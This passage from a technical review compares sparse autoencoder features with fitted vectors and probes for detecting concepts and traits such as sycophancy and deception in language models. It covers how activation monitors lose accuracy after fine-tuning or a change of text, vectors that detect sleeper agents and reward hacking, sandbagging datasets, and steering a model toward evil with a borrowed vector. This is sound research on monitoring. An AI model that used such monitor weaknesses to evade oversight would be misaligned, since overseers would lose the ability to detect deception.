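After training, a sparse autoencoder's features are numbered but not labeled. To label a feature, researchers typically collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write these labels. Among the eight features whose activity differed most between sentences with and without the phrase "living room", one was labeled "mentions of living rooms" and another "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". A feature can therefore track a concept in one dataset even when its label describes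 something else.

A label based on the texts that most activate a feature also doesn't show how many instances of the concept the feature misses. Barez and colleagues list two known SAE failures that cause such misses. In feature splitting, the SAE divides a broad concept among several narrow features. In feature absorption, a narrow feature activates instead of a broader one in some cases where both apply.

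Suppose an SAE splits sycophancy into five features, each active on a different fifth of sycophantic replies and never on candid ones. If we score replies by one feature, a random sycophantic reply outscores a candid one 20% of the time, and the two tie at zero the other 80%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.6. Scoring each reply by its highest activation among the five features would give an AUROC of 1. A user who looked at the texts that most strongly activate any one feature would see only convincing examples of sycophancy, with no sign that the feature misses most cases.

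### AxBench: label-chosen features against fitted vectors

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with fitted vectors at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2-2B and 9B models, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia, so every concept had a feature with a matching label, which a user looking for an arbitrary trait can't count on finding.

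For each concept, the positive examples were replies to instructions that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept. The negative examples were the Gemma model's ordinary replies to other instructions. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. The test set also included hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about riverbanks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

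ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect a concept, through its dot product with the activation, and to make the model express the concept when the direction is added. The supervised steering vector is trained only to make the model express the concept. Linear artificial tomography takes the principal component of the differences between randomly paired examples. The two gradient methods trace a classifier's output back to individual tokens. "SAE, by label" is the feature whose label supplied the concept, and "SAE, by data" (SAE-A in the paper) is the feature that best separates the training examples. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well a steered reply expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

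| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean AUROC | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.894 |
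| SAE, by data | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, by label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 | 0.105 |
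| Integrated gradients | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 | 0.426 | – |
| Input times gradient | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 | 0.246 | – |

The difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 detected concepts best, with no statistically significant difference between them. The features chosen by label did significantly worse and scored closer to chance than to the difference of means.

Sparse features chosen by their labels still performed poorly when the concept was rare, a setting that might favor them because they should stay inactive on most texts. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, and the ranking hardly changed.

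A mismatch between the model and the SAE doesn't seem to explain the result either. For the 2B model, the researchers had to use SAEs trained on the base model because none existed for the instruction-tuned version. But the label-chosen features did even worse in the 9B model, for which the researchers report no such problem. They attribute part of the deficit to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

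### How much of the deficit comes from picking the feature?

Wu and colleagues used 144 training examples to choose a feature. They took each feature's highest activity on each example, computed the AUROC from these values, and kept the feature with the highest AUROC. Choosing features this way instead of by label raised the mean AUROC on the test examples from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed 90% of the gap to the difference of means. So the dictionary usually contains a feature that separates the examples well, but often its label isn't the one that matches the trait.

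The improvement isn't just luck from searching so many features. With 72 examples on each side, a useless feature's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the best of 16,000 independent useless features would reach roughly 0.7 on the training examples. But its AUROC would fall back to 0.5 on the test examples.

A high test score still doesn't show that the SAE has learned the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze core parts of SAEs at their random starting values. Classifiers that used a few features from these SAEs were still accurate on concepts such as sentiment, profession, language and news topic. If a concept is easy to separate, then among tens of thousands of arbitrary directions, some will separate it. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working detector, but it weakens the claim that the chosen feature is one of the model's own concepts.

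Part of the improvement may also come from how Wu and colleagues made the examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. A method that uses the training examples can therefore benefit from detecting GPT-4o-mini's style, while choosing a feature by its label gives no such advantage. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits this advantage, but the AUROC covers both kinds of negative. Bad feature selection may therefore explain somewhat less than 90% of the gap.

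Choosing a feature by data also gives up the main convenience of SAEs, that they need no labeled examples. A difference of means computed from the same 144 examples detects slightly better than the chosen feature. At the price Wu and colleagues quote, less than $0.00006 per example, all 144 cost under a cent.

### Do several features work better than one?

If an SAE has split a concept across several features, a detector that combines them should recover some of what each one misses. Kantamneni and colleagues tested such detectors, called sparse probes, on 113 yes-or-no datasets, whose tasks include identifying front-page headlines, happy tweets and sentences that follow logically from others. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those features' activities at the last token of each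 text. The main results are from layer 20 of Gemma 2-9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers tested whether adding sparse probes to a set of five standard methods would improve performance. For each dataset, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including sparse probes slightly lowered average performance.

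The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a basis of meaningful features might stop a probe from learning noise. They tried as few as 2 training examples, classes as small as 5% of the data, and datasets with up to half the labels randomly flipped. On average, sparse probes did not improve results in any of these conditions.

Sparse probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test examples differed from the training examples. The eight datasets used to test this had changes such as a different language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. In three of these tasks, the researchers had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but they concluded that the third needed all eight features.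 Labels can therefore help remove bad features from a probe, but not reliably.

SAEs that allowed more active features per token gave better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. This fits the idea that sparsity discards weak evidence. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports an extreme case. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted errors in a neutrino's reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the paper's tests for that concept.

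Gadgil and colleagues tried to make SAEs more complete by combining several. One method pooled the features of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, because such SAEs learn partly different features. The other trained each new SAE on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. They report that these ensembles detected concepts better than a single SAE on three language models, the largest being Gemma 2-2B. That is a reason to use more than one SAE, but beating a single SAE is much easier than matching a difference of means.

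### Does the ranking hold for concepts with many values?

A concept such as "animals" has many values, and one direction may not represent them all. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six such concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It measured only steering, so its results are at best indirect evidence about reading.

Some of their methods produce one direction, and others produce an affine subspace, which is a central point plus any combination of several directions. The researchers sampled points from each and mixed them into the model's activations as it wrote. A judge model scored the text for the concept, fluency and how well it followed the instruction. To this they added a score for the variety of things the text mentioned, such as animals and countries. The table gives the combined score, from 0 to 2, averaged over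 concepts.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from differences of class means | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| SAE features, by data | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Single difference of means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

ReFT-r1 was the best vector method for steering in AxBench, but it came last among these methods in all four models, even when the score left out variety. SAE features did about as well as a single difference of means, given how much the scores varied across concepts and subsets of the data. As in AxBench, prompting beat every vector method in the three larger models.

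The subspace methods beat the SAE features in all four models, but the comparison was uneven. Appapogu and colleagues centered the subspaces on the average activation for the concept and the SAE features on zero. They found that most of the subspaces' advantage over methods without a center came from the center rather than the choice of directions.

If we subtract a center c before projecting onto a single unit-length vector v, the score becomes h·v − c·v. Every score shifts by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same. The subspaces' advantage in this benchmark is therefore no reason to expect them to detect a trait better. To find out which of many values is present, a user can read with a separate vector for each one, as in the study of 171 emotions.

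### Can SAEs reveal traits nobody thought to test?

The best argument for SAEs is that the user doesn't have to know in advance what to look for, as they do with a fitted vector. One SAE supplies thousands of features, and some may be active on a behavior that nobody thought to put in a dataset. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and consider the two approaches complementary.

A feature that detects a trait poorly can still help people discover it. In the example of sycophancy split into five features, each one misses 80% of cases, but one flagged transcript may be enough for a person to notice the problem. They can then collect examples and fit a vector to measure how common sycophancy is. However, SAEs miss some features, so the absence of a "sabotage" feature isn't evidence that the model has no tendency to sabotage.

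Simpler methods may also lead to similar discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues initially found SAEs promising for spotting mislabeled data and misleading correlations in datasets, but simple baselines achieved similar results. These were flaws in datasets, though, and an unexpected trait in a model may be harder to find without a list of features to search.

Research on personality has not tested the argument directly. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) used SAE features to study the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote 12,000 social media updates with varying levels of each trait. The researchers averaged the activations for updates with scores of 1 to 3 on a nine-point scale, and separately for those with scores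 of 7 to 9. They passed both averages through the encoder and chose the features that differed most. They then steered the model with those features' decoder vectors and had language models and people judge the output.

The study used contrast data to choose the features, so it doesn't show that an SAE can find a personality trait without labels. It also tested steering, not reading. The main advantage of its method over a difference of means is that a researcher can inspect each chosen feature separately. If the features for conscientiousness turned out to concern diets and schedules, researchers could remove them.

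Averaging before encoding can also miss relevant features. Suppose that before σ sets negative values to zero, a feature has the value 9 on 10% of the high-trait texts and −1 on the rest. These values average 0, so the feature is inactive on the averaged activation. If we encode each text first and then average, the feature's mean activity is 0.9. Kantamneni and colleagues encode first, which is safer for traits that show in only some texts.

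### From text concepts to traits of the model

AxBench and the sparse-probing datasets test whether a method can detect what a text contains when the model reads it. Either someone else wrote the text or the model wrote it earlier. Someone who monitors a chatbot for sycophancy wants to know about the model's own behavior instead. The reply "Yes, you're right" can be sycophantic or accurate, depending on whether the user is right.

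In AxBench, counting words gave an AUROC of 0.914, almost the same as an SAE feature chosen using data. Many of AxBench's concepts must therefore be recognizable from vocabulary, which would not help with the two identical replies above. Every method will probably score lower on traits that vocabulary doesn't reveal, and the ranking of the best few methods could change, since their scores differed by 0.02 or 0.03.

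The poor result for label-chosen features seems more likely to carry over to traits. If automatic labels tend to miss abstract concepts, they should be even less reliable for dispositions than for topics. A feature labeled "deception" may also be active on texts that are merely about deception, a kind of false positive that Anthropic had to filter out. A researcher fitting a vector can include such texts as negative examples, which isn't possible when choosing a ready-made SAE feature by its label.

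A fitted vector has this advantage only if its data include the right negatives. If the new texts differ from the training data as much as the role-play scenarios did for Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, a ready-made feature could match or outperform the fitted vector, even though it would perform worse on the data used for fitting.

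## Does a vector still work on another model, a later checkpoint or a different kind of text?

A vector made on one model usually works on close relatives of that model, though often less well. Using it on an unrelated model requires first learning a map between the two models' activations. Most of the evidence comes from steering. Tests of reading mostly cover properties of a prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, so we know much less about how well a vector from another model measures a trait like sycophancy in a model's own replies.

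### Why related models share directions

The coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. If we rotated every activation in a model and adjusted the weights that read from and write to the stream to match, the model would produce the same text, but its trait vectors would point in different directions. We therefore have no reason to expect two models trained from different random starting weights to use the same direction for a trait. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them only partly, so each direction tends to stay close to where it was.

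A vector can still read a trait well after the trait's direction has moved a fair amount. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the direction by an angle θ and doesn't change the spread within each group. The gap between the trait and non-trait groups, measured along the old vector, is then cos θ times its original size. For two bell-shaped groups 3 standard deviations apart, a rotation of 30 degrees lowers AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.967. AUROC falls to 0.74 if the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.3.

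A threshold transfers less reliably than the vector itself. If fine-tuning shifts all the activations by the same amount along the vector, AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold could flag every reply or none.

### Reading an updated model

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a logistic regression probe on each of four base models to separate harmful from harmless requests. The requests came from XSTest, where alarming words appear in both kinds of request (killing a Python process, killing a person). Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1.

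The difference-of-means vector between harmful and harmless requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation between the groups, more than the 82 to 86% that the cosine of the rotation angle predicts. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy, so measuring the angle between an old and a new vector can't replace testing the old one.

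*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models, froze them, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model, which stores its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, monitored property, update, layer and training sample.

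| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The losses depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all updates, the share that lost at least 0.05 was 57% for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe trained on XSTest. Tsatsos's good results also came from XSTest probes, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each model, whereas Duan pooled six fixed layers.

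*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) followed Duan's setup with two Qwen2.5 models and found that reused XSTest probes performed clearly worse after training made the models refuse more requests. Quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

A small loss in AUROC can accompany a large drop in detection when a monitor has to keep false alarms rare. In Duan's study, the median AUROC loss for harmful requests was only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC loss was 0.014 and the share caught fell by 12 points.

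The information is usually still in the activations after an update. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Another repair realigns the updated model's activations and needs no labeled examples. In a targeted test, it fixed all 111 cases that needed fixing. Realignment is therefore worth trying before collecting new labels if a user can run both versions of the model.

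SAEs also carry over to related models, with exceptions. Tsatsos cites a study by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B reconstructed the chat model's activations almost as well as an SAE trained on the chat model. For the first Gemma 2B model, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Even when an SAE reconstructs activations well, its features may not keep their meaning. In a later study that Tsatsos cites, features from base models stayed relevant in chat models but were active in different patterns.

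These experiments mostly test properties of text rather than dispositions of the model. Of the results Tsatsos cites, the closest to a test of behavior is from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who used vectors to read "sleeper agents", models trained to behave harmfully after a trigger. The vectors worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents shared a base model, but not across base models. A sleeper agent's switch into harmful behavior is unusually sharp, so a vector for an ordinary trait may not transfer as well.

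### Vectors from earlier in training

A vector for a finished model can also come from its pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. They then used the vectors to steer the finished chat model, and repeated the study on Apertus-8B.

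Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers changed the persona-vector pipeline. For example, they described a character called Alex as cruel or kind and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do with a neighbor's lost wallet. They still filtered the outputs with a judge model and computed the vector as a difference of means.

The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of OLMo's pretraining. They had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, yet they still steered the chat model towards the trait. The result varied by trait:

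- Evil reached its full steering effect on OLMo's own checkpoints after about 12 billion tokens. In Apertus, however, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, most of the way through pretraining, had almost no effect on the chat model.
- Sycophantic and impolite vectors from early checkpoints mostly still worked on the Apertus chat model.
- Humor barely emerged by the end of OLMo's pretraining, but Apertus was easier to steer towards it.

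In both models, vectors from later checkpoints generally had a larger effect on the chat model. Some early vectors steered their own checkpoints as strongly as later vectors steered theirs, even though the early checkpoints seldom expressed the trait when asked. An early vector may therefore still be useful, but one from a later checkpoint is the better choice when both are available.

All of these tests measured steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list monitoring fine-tuning as a use of persona vectors. This requires reading several versions of a model with one vector, but they didn't test how accurate such readings are. With a cosine of 0.3 and groups 3 standard deviations apart, the earlier calculation predicts an AUROC of 0.74, too low for most monitoring. The true value could be higher or lower, because fine-tuning also changes how far apart the groups are.

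Steering tests can also underestimate how well a vector reads a trait. In OLMo, the evil and sycophantic vectors lost much of their steering effect after direct preference optimization, a stage that trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Either the trait's direction moved, which would make the old vector worse at reading, or the model learned to behave well even when its activations point towards the trait, in which case the old vector would still read the trait as well as before.

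### When the model refuses to supply examples

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found a case where only a borrowed vector was available. They used the persona-vector pipeline to audit two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for 53 traits relevant to therapy, teaching, agentic tasks and general style. They steered each model with up to 2.5 times the vector.

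A trait counted as natural if its average score without steering was at least 70 out of 100 and steering added at most 10 points. A trait that scored below 70 without steering counted as steerable if steering added at least 10 points, and as intractable if steering barely changed the score.

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | 1 | 5 |
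| No vector from standard extraction | 0 | 1 (evil) |

Both models naturally showed all nine agentic traits, such as "resourceful" and "collaborative". Steering produced the largest gains in traits that the models don't normally show, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. The best layer for steering was most often layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss, so a layer number that works in one model is a poor guide to another.

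The evil vector failed because gpt-oss refused to answer in character when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so the contrast had no replies showing the trait. Zeng and colleagues then used a public fine-tuned variant of the same model that was much less restrained. Its replies averaged 56 for evil under the evil prompts and 4 under the opposite prompts. Adding a vector built from these replies to the original model raised its evil score to 62 at the best layer and strength.

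Here a borrowed vector succeeded where one built on the spot failed, but the evidence is limited. The score of 62 is the best of many settings, the judge was gpt-oss-20b itself, and the researchers didn't compare the vector with random vectors of the same length. The scores also had a standard deviation of 44, so on this scale most replies must have been near 0 or 100. The vector seems to have worked fully on some prompts and hardly at all on others. In some of the failures, the model began to reason towards a harmful answer, then returned to its safety policy.

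Zeng and colleagues measured only steering, so we don't know how well the borrowed vector would detect evil replies. A simple test would be to run the original model over the variant's evil and harmless replies, project its activations onto the vector, and compute AUROC. One could also build a new vector from these activations, since the original model doesn't have to write the evil text itself. That vector would come from the original model, but it would represent text the model was given rather than text it generated.

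The audit also tested 171 pairs of traits by steering Qwen with two vectors at once. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steering towards each alone, and in another 67 one trait dominated. Reading doesn't have this problem because a projection leaves the activations unchanged, so a user can score the same reply with any number of vectors.

### How much steering is lost between siblings

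Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured more systematically how much of a vector's effect is lost when it is moved between related models. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's accuracy on mathematics problems, then moved the vectors to another model in the same family. The table gives the gain from the transferred vectors as a share of the gain from vectors trained on that second model. A value of 1 means the transferred vectors worked as well as the model's own, and a negative value means they lowered accuracy.

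| Recipient | Vectors from base | From instruct | From math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | – | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.94 | – | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.55 | – | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 0.32 | 0.05 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | 0.28 | No model |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.74 | – | No model |

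The two Llama swaps kept 0.28 and 0.74 of the gain. Across all 14 swaps, the median was 0.34 and the range was much wider. In all three families, base vectors worked better in the instruct model than instruct vectors did in the base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also moved vectors from base to chat models, so their results may be better than they would be in the other direction.

These numbers measure steering, so they are weak evidence about reading. The vectors were trained with reinforcement learning to raise accuracy, and a vector can do that without representing reasoning. A vector that Sinii and colleagues trained only for Qwen's last layer mostly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt produced about 75% of the vector's gain.

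### Mapping a vector to an unrelated model

To move a vector between unrelated models, one can run both models on the same ordinary texts and learn how their activations correspond. Sadeghi and Becker fitted an affine map from model A to model B:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where M is a matrix and b an offset. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and a vector δ in model A becomes Mδ in model B.

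Reading requires a different rule, because the goal is to reproduce the score that vector w gives in model A. This takes a map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting it into the score gives

w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The vector for reading model B is therefore Nᵀw. The constant w·c shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't change AUROC, but the old threshold needs to move by w·c.

For example, suppose model B stores the first coordinate at twice the scale, so that (x,y) becomes (2x,y). The vector (1,1) then becomes (2,1) for steering and (0.5,1) for reading. The activations (3,1) and (1,4) have dot products of 4 and 5 with the original vector. In model B, these activations become (6,1) and (2,4). Their dot products with the reading vector are still 4 and 5, but with the steering vector they are 13 and 8, which reverses the order.

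Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They fitted the maps without concept labels. The mapped reading vectors kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own vectors. If the target's own vector has an AUROC of 0.97, the mapped vector would score roughly 0.88 to 0.93. They used the target's labeled data to choose how strongly to adjust for covariance, so a user without labels might get somewhat worse results.

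In 11 of 12 comparisons, the mapped difference of means lost more of its steering effect than the mapped probe lost of its reading performance. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, so this is only a tendency. It suggests that poor steering after transfer is weak evidence that reading has failed. However, both concepts are properties of text the model processes, and nobody seems to have published the same test for a behavioral trait such as sycophancy.

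Other work on maps measures steering:

- *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps vectors from a small model to a larger one. Its formula adds the map's offset to the mapped vector, although the offset should cancel for a difference of means. A large offset would push all transferred vectors in the same direction.
- *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map to the vectors that models use to convert activations into output tokens. Vectors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models had mostly similar effects on the 8-billion-parameter model to its own vectors.
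- *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) steered models to answer in another language. The transferred vectors worked for some languages but not others, and results were weaker for instructions about format.
- *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) learns a rotation from one set of concepts and uses it to transfer vectors for others. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the rules for reading and steering give the same vector.

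Computing a new vector is often simpler than using a map. Contrast pairs are text that any model can process, so someone who has the original pairs can record the new model's activations on them and compute the vector from those. A map is most useful when the pairs are unavailable, or when the original vector depended on replies that the new model doesn't produce.

### Moving a vector to other kinds of text

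A vector can also fail on the model it came from when the kind of text changes. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built 36 vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or frequent rhetorical questions, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They derived the vectors from answers to short general questions, then used them to steer the models in writing summaries and emails.

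Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person and organizing text under headers transferred poorly in both models. Some styles became stronger, most clearly the style of a tweet. Subbiah and colleagues chose each vector's layer and strength using the general questions, which favors that setting. They also scored the two settings with different judges and scales, which may explain some of the apparent changes.

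Subbiah and colleagues warn that vectors may also be unreliable for monitoring text unlike the data they were extracted from. Their experiment measured only steering, so it doesn't test this. Steering with a vector may fail to put rhymes in a summary even if the same vector would detect rhymes in a summary that has them.

Steering doesn't always weaken when a vector is used on a different kind of text from the one it was built from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built evil vectors for OLMo from three kinds of text: a description of a character, a dialogue and a story. The cosines between the vectors were all below 0.5. The table shows how much each vector raised the evil score on each kind of text.

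| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

The story vector steered dialogues better than the dialogue vector did. But when the researchers repeated the extraction and scoring with another judge model, the dialogue vector did best on dialogues, scoring 48 to the story vector's 34. In Apertus, the vector built from the matching kind of text did best on all three kinds. It is therefore safer to use a vector built from the same kind of text, though vectors from other kinds often work.

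*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that a steering vector transferred better between languages that the model represents similarly. A vector built from English replies may need a separate check before anyone uses it on a language that the model represents very differently. Until someone tests how well vectors for reading traits transfer between languages, the same caution applies to them.

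The direct evidence on reading is mixed. Tsatsos cites a study by Bergen and colleagues (2026) in which difference-of-means vectors built from synthetic examples also detected reward hacking in test environments they were not built for. That is encouraging because reward hacking is a behavior of the model. But the hallucination detectors that Beaglehole and colleagues built with logistic regression and recursive feature machines were less accurate on general text than on question answering. Tsatsos also trained probes on XSTest and tested them on another benchmark, where they flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful. A user would have to measure the false-alarm rate again on a new kind of text, even if the model hasn't changed.

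## How much does the wording of the contrast decide what the vector detects?

Two people who use the same model and example texts can still get vectors that detect different things if they word the contrast differently. Researchers have measured this effect for deception and evaluation awareness, and in both cases the wording mattered far more than the example texts. For evaluation awareness, changing the wording could even reverse the conclusion about whether larger models show more of the trait.

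### Two thousand deception probes

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recipe for deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The model processes fixed statements, such as one about the blue whale, under an instruction to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. The recipe leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't learn whether the statement turns out to be true. A logistic regression then learns to predict which instruction came before the statement.

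The recipe leaves four choices open: the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the tokens to use and the layer. Natarajan and colleagues assembled 57 pairs of instructions. Sixteen pairs each targeted one kind of deception, such as white lies, bluffing or forgery. Another 34 expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words, and seven were controls about things like joking and role-play. The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of the four choices, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

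| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In Gemma, changing the instructions typically moved AUROC about five times as far as changing the layer. This figure is the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is the square root of the ratio of the variances (√(70.6/2.7) ≈ 5.1).

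These shares depend on which options the researchers tried. The sweep covered only three layers of Gemma and twelve sets of short factual statements, while the instructions ranged from plain honesty to making up sources. More varied layers or texts would probably have reduced the instructions' share. However, the result is unlikely to be specific to Gemma, because two quite different models matched closely.

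### Matching the instructions to the kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues then tested the Gemma probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies. The datasets included lies told under pressure, fictional scenarios with a reason to lie, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

| Choice of instruction pair | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
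| Best pair for each dataset, chosen after the fact | 0.797 |

The last figure is a ceiling because the researchers tested all 16 deception-type probes against a dataset's correct labels and reported the best result. Someone with unlabeled text can't choose a probe this way. Choosing the highest score also inflates the result through luck. One dataset has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies. If 16 probes each had a true AUROC of 0.70 on such data and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.83. The real inflation must be smaller because the probes score the same replies and tend to make the same errors.

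Two further tests suggest that part of the gain is real. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so the matching probe was fixed in advance. That probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8, where 3 would be expected by chance. However, the model was prompted to deceive in these datasets, which resembles the way the probes were made.

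The 0.797 is the upper limit only for choosing among these pairs. The researchers also trained probes directly on 80% of each target dataset and tested them on the rest, and AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So in almost every dataset, some direction separates honest replies from deceptive ones nearly perfectly, and the instruction contrasts didn't find it. That direction may not represent deception, because a probe trained on one dataset can use anything that distinguishes its two groups, including their prompts. The test set for the smallest dataset also contained only about 11 replies.

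The results behind this average also differ widely between datasets. In one where the model tries to convince a user of something, the default pair already reached 0.984, and the best alternative added 0.001. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know, the default pair scored 0.374. A pair about giving the convenient answer instead of the accurate one raised this to 0.697. The default score is worse than chance, and reversing the sign of the default probe would have given 0.626, so most of the improvement comes from no longer ranking the replies backwards.

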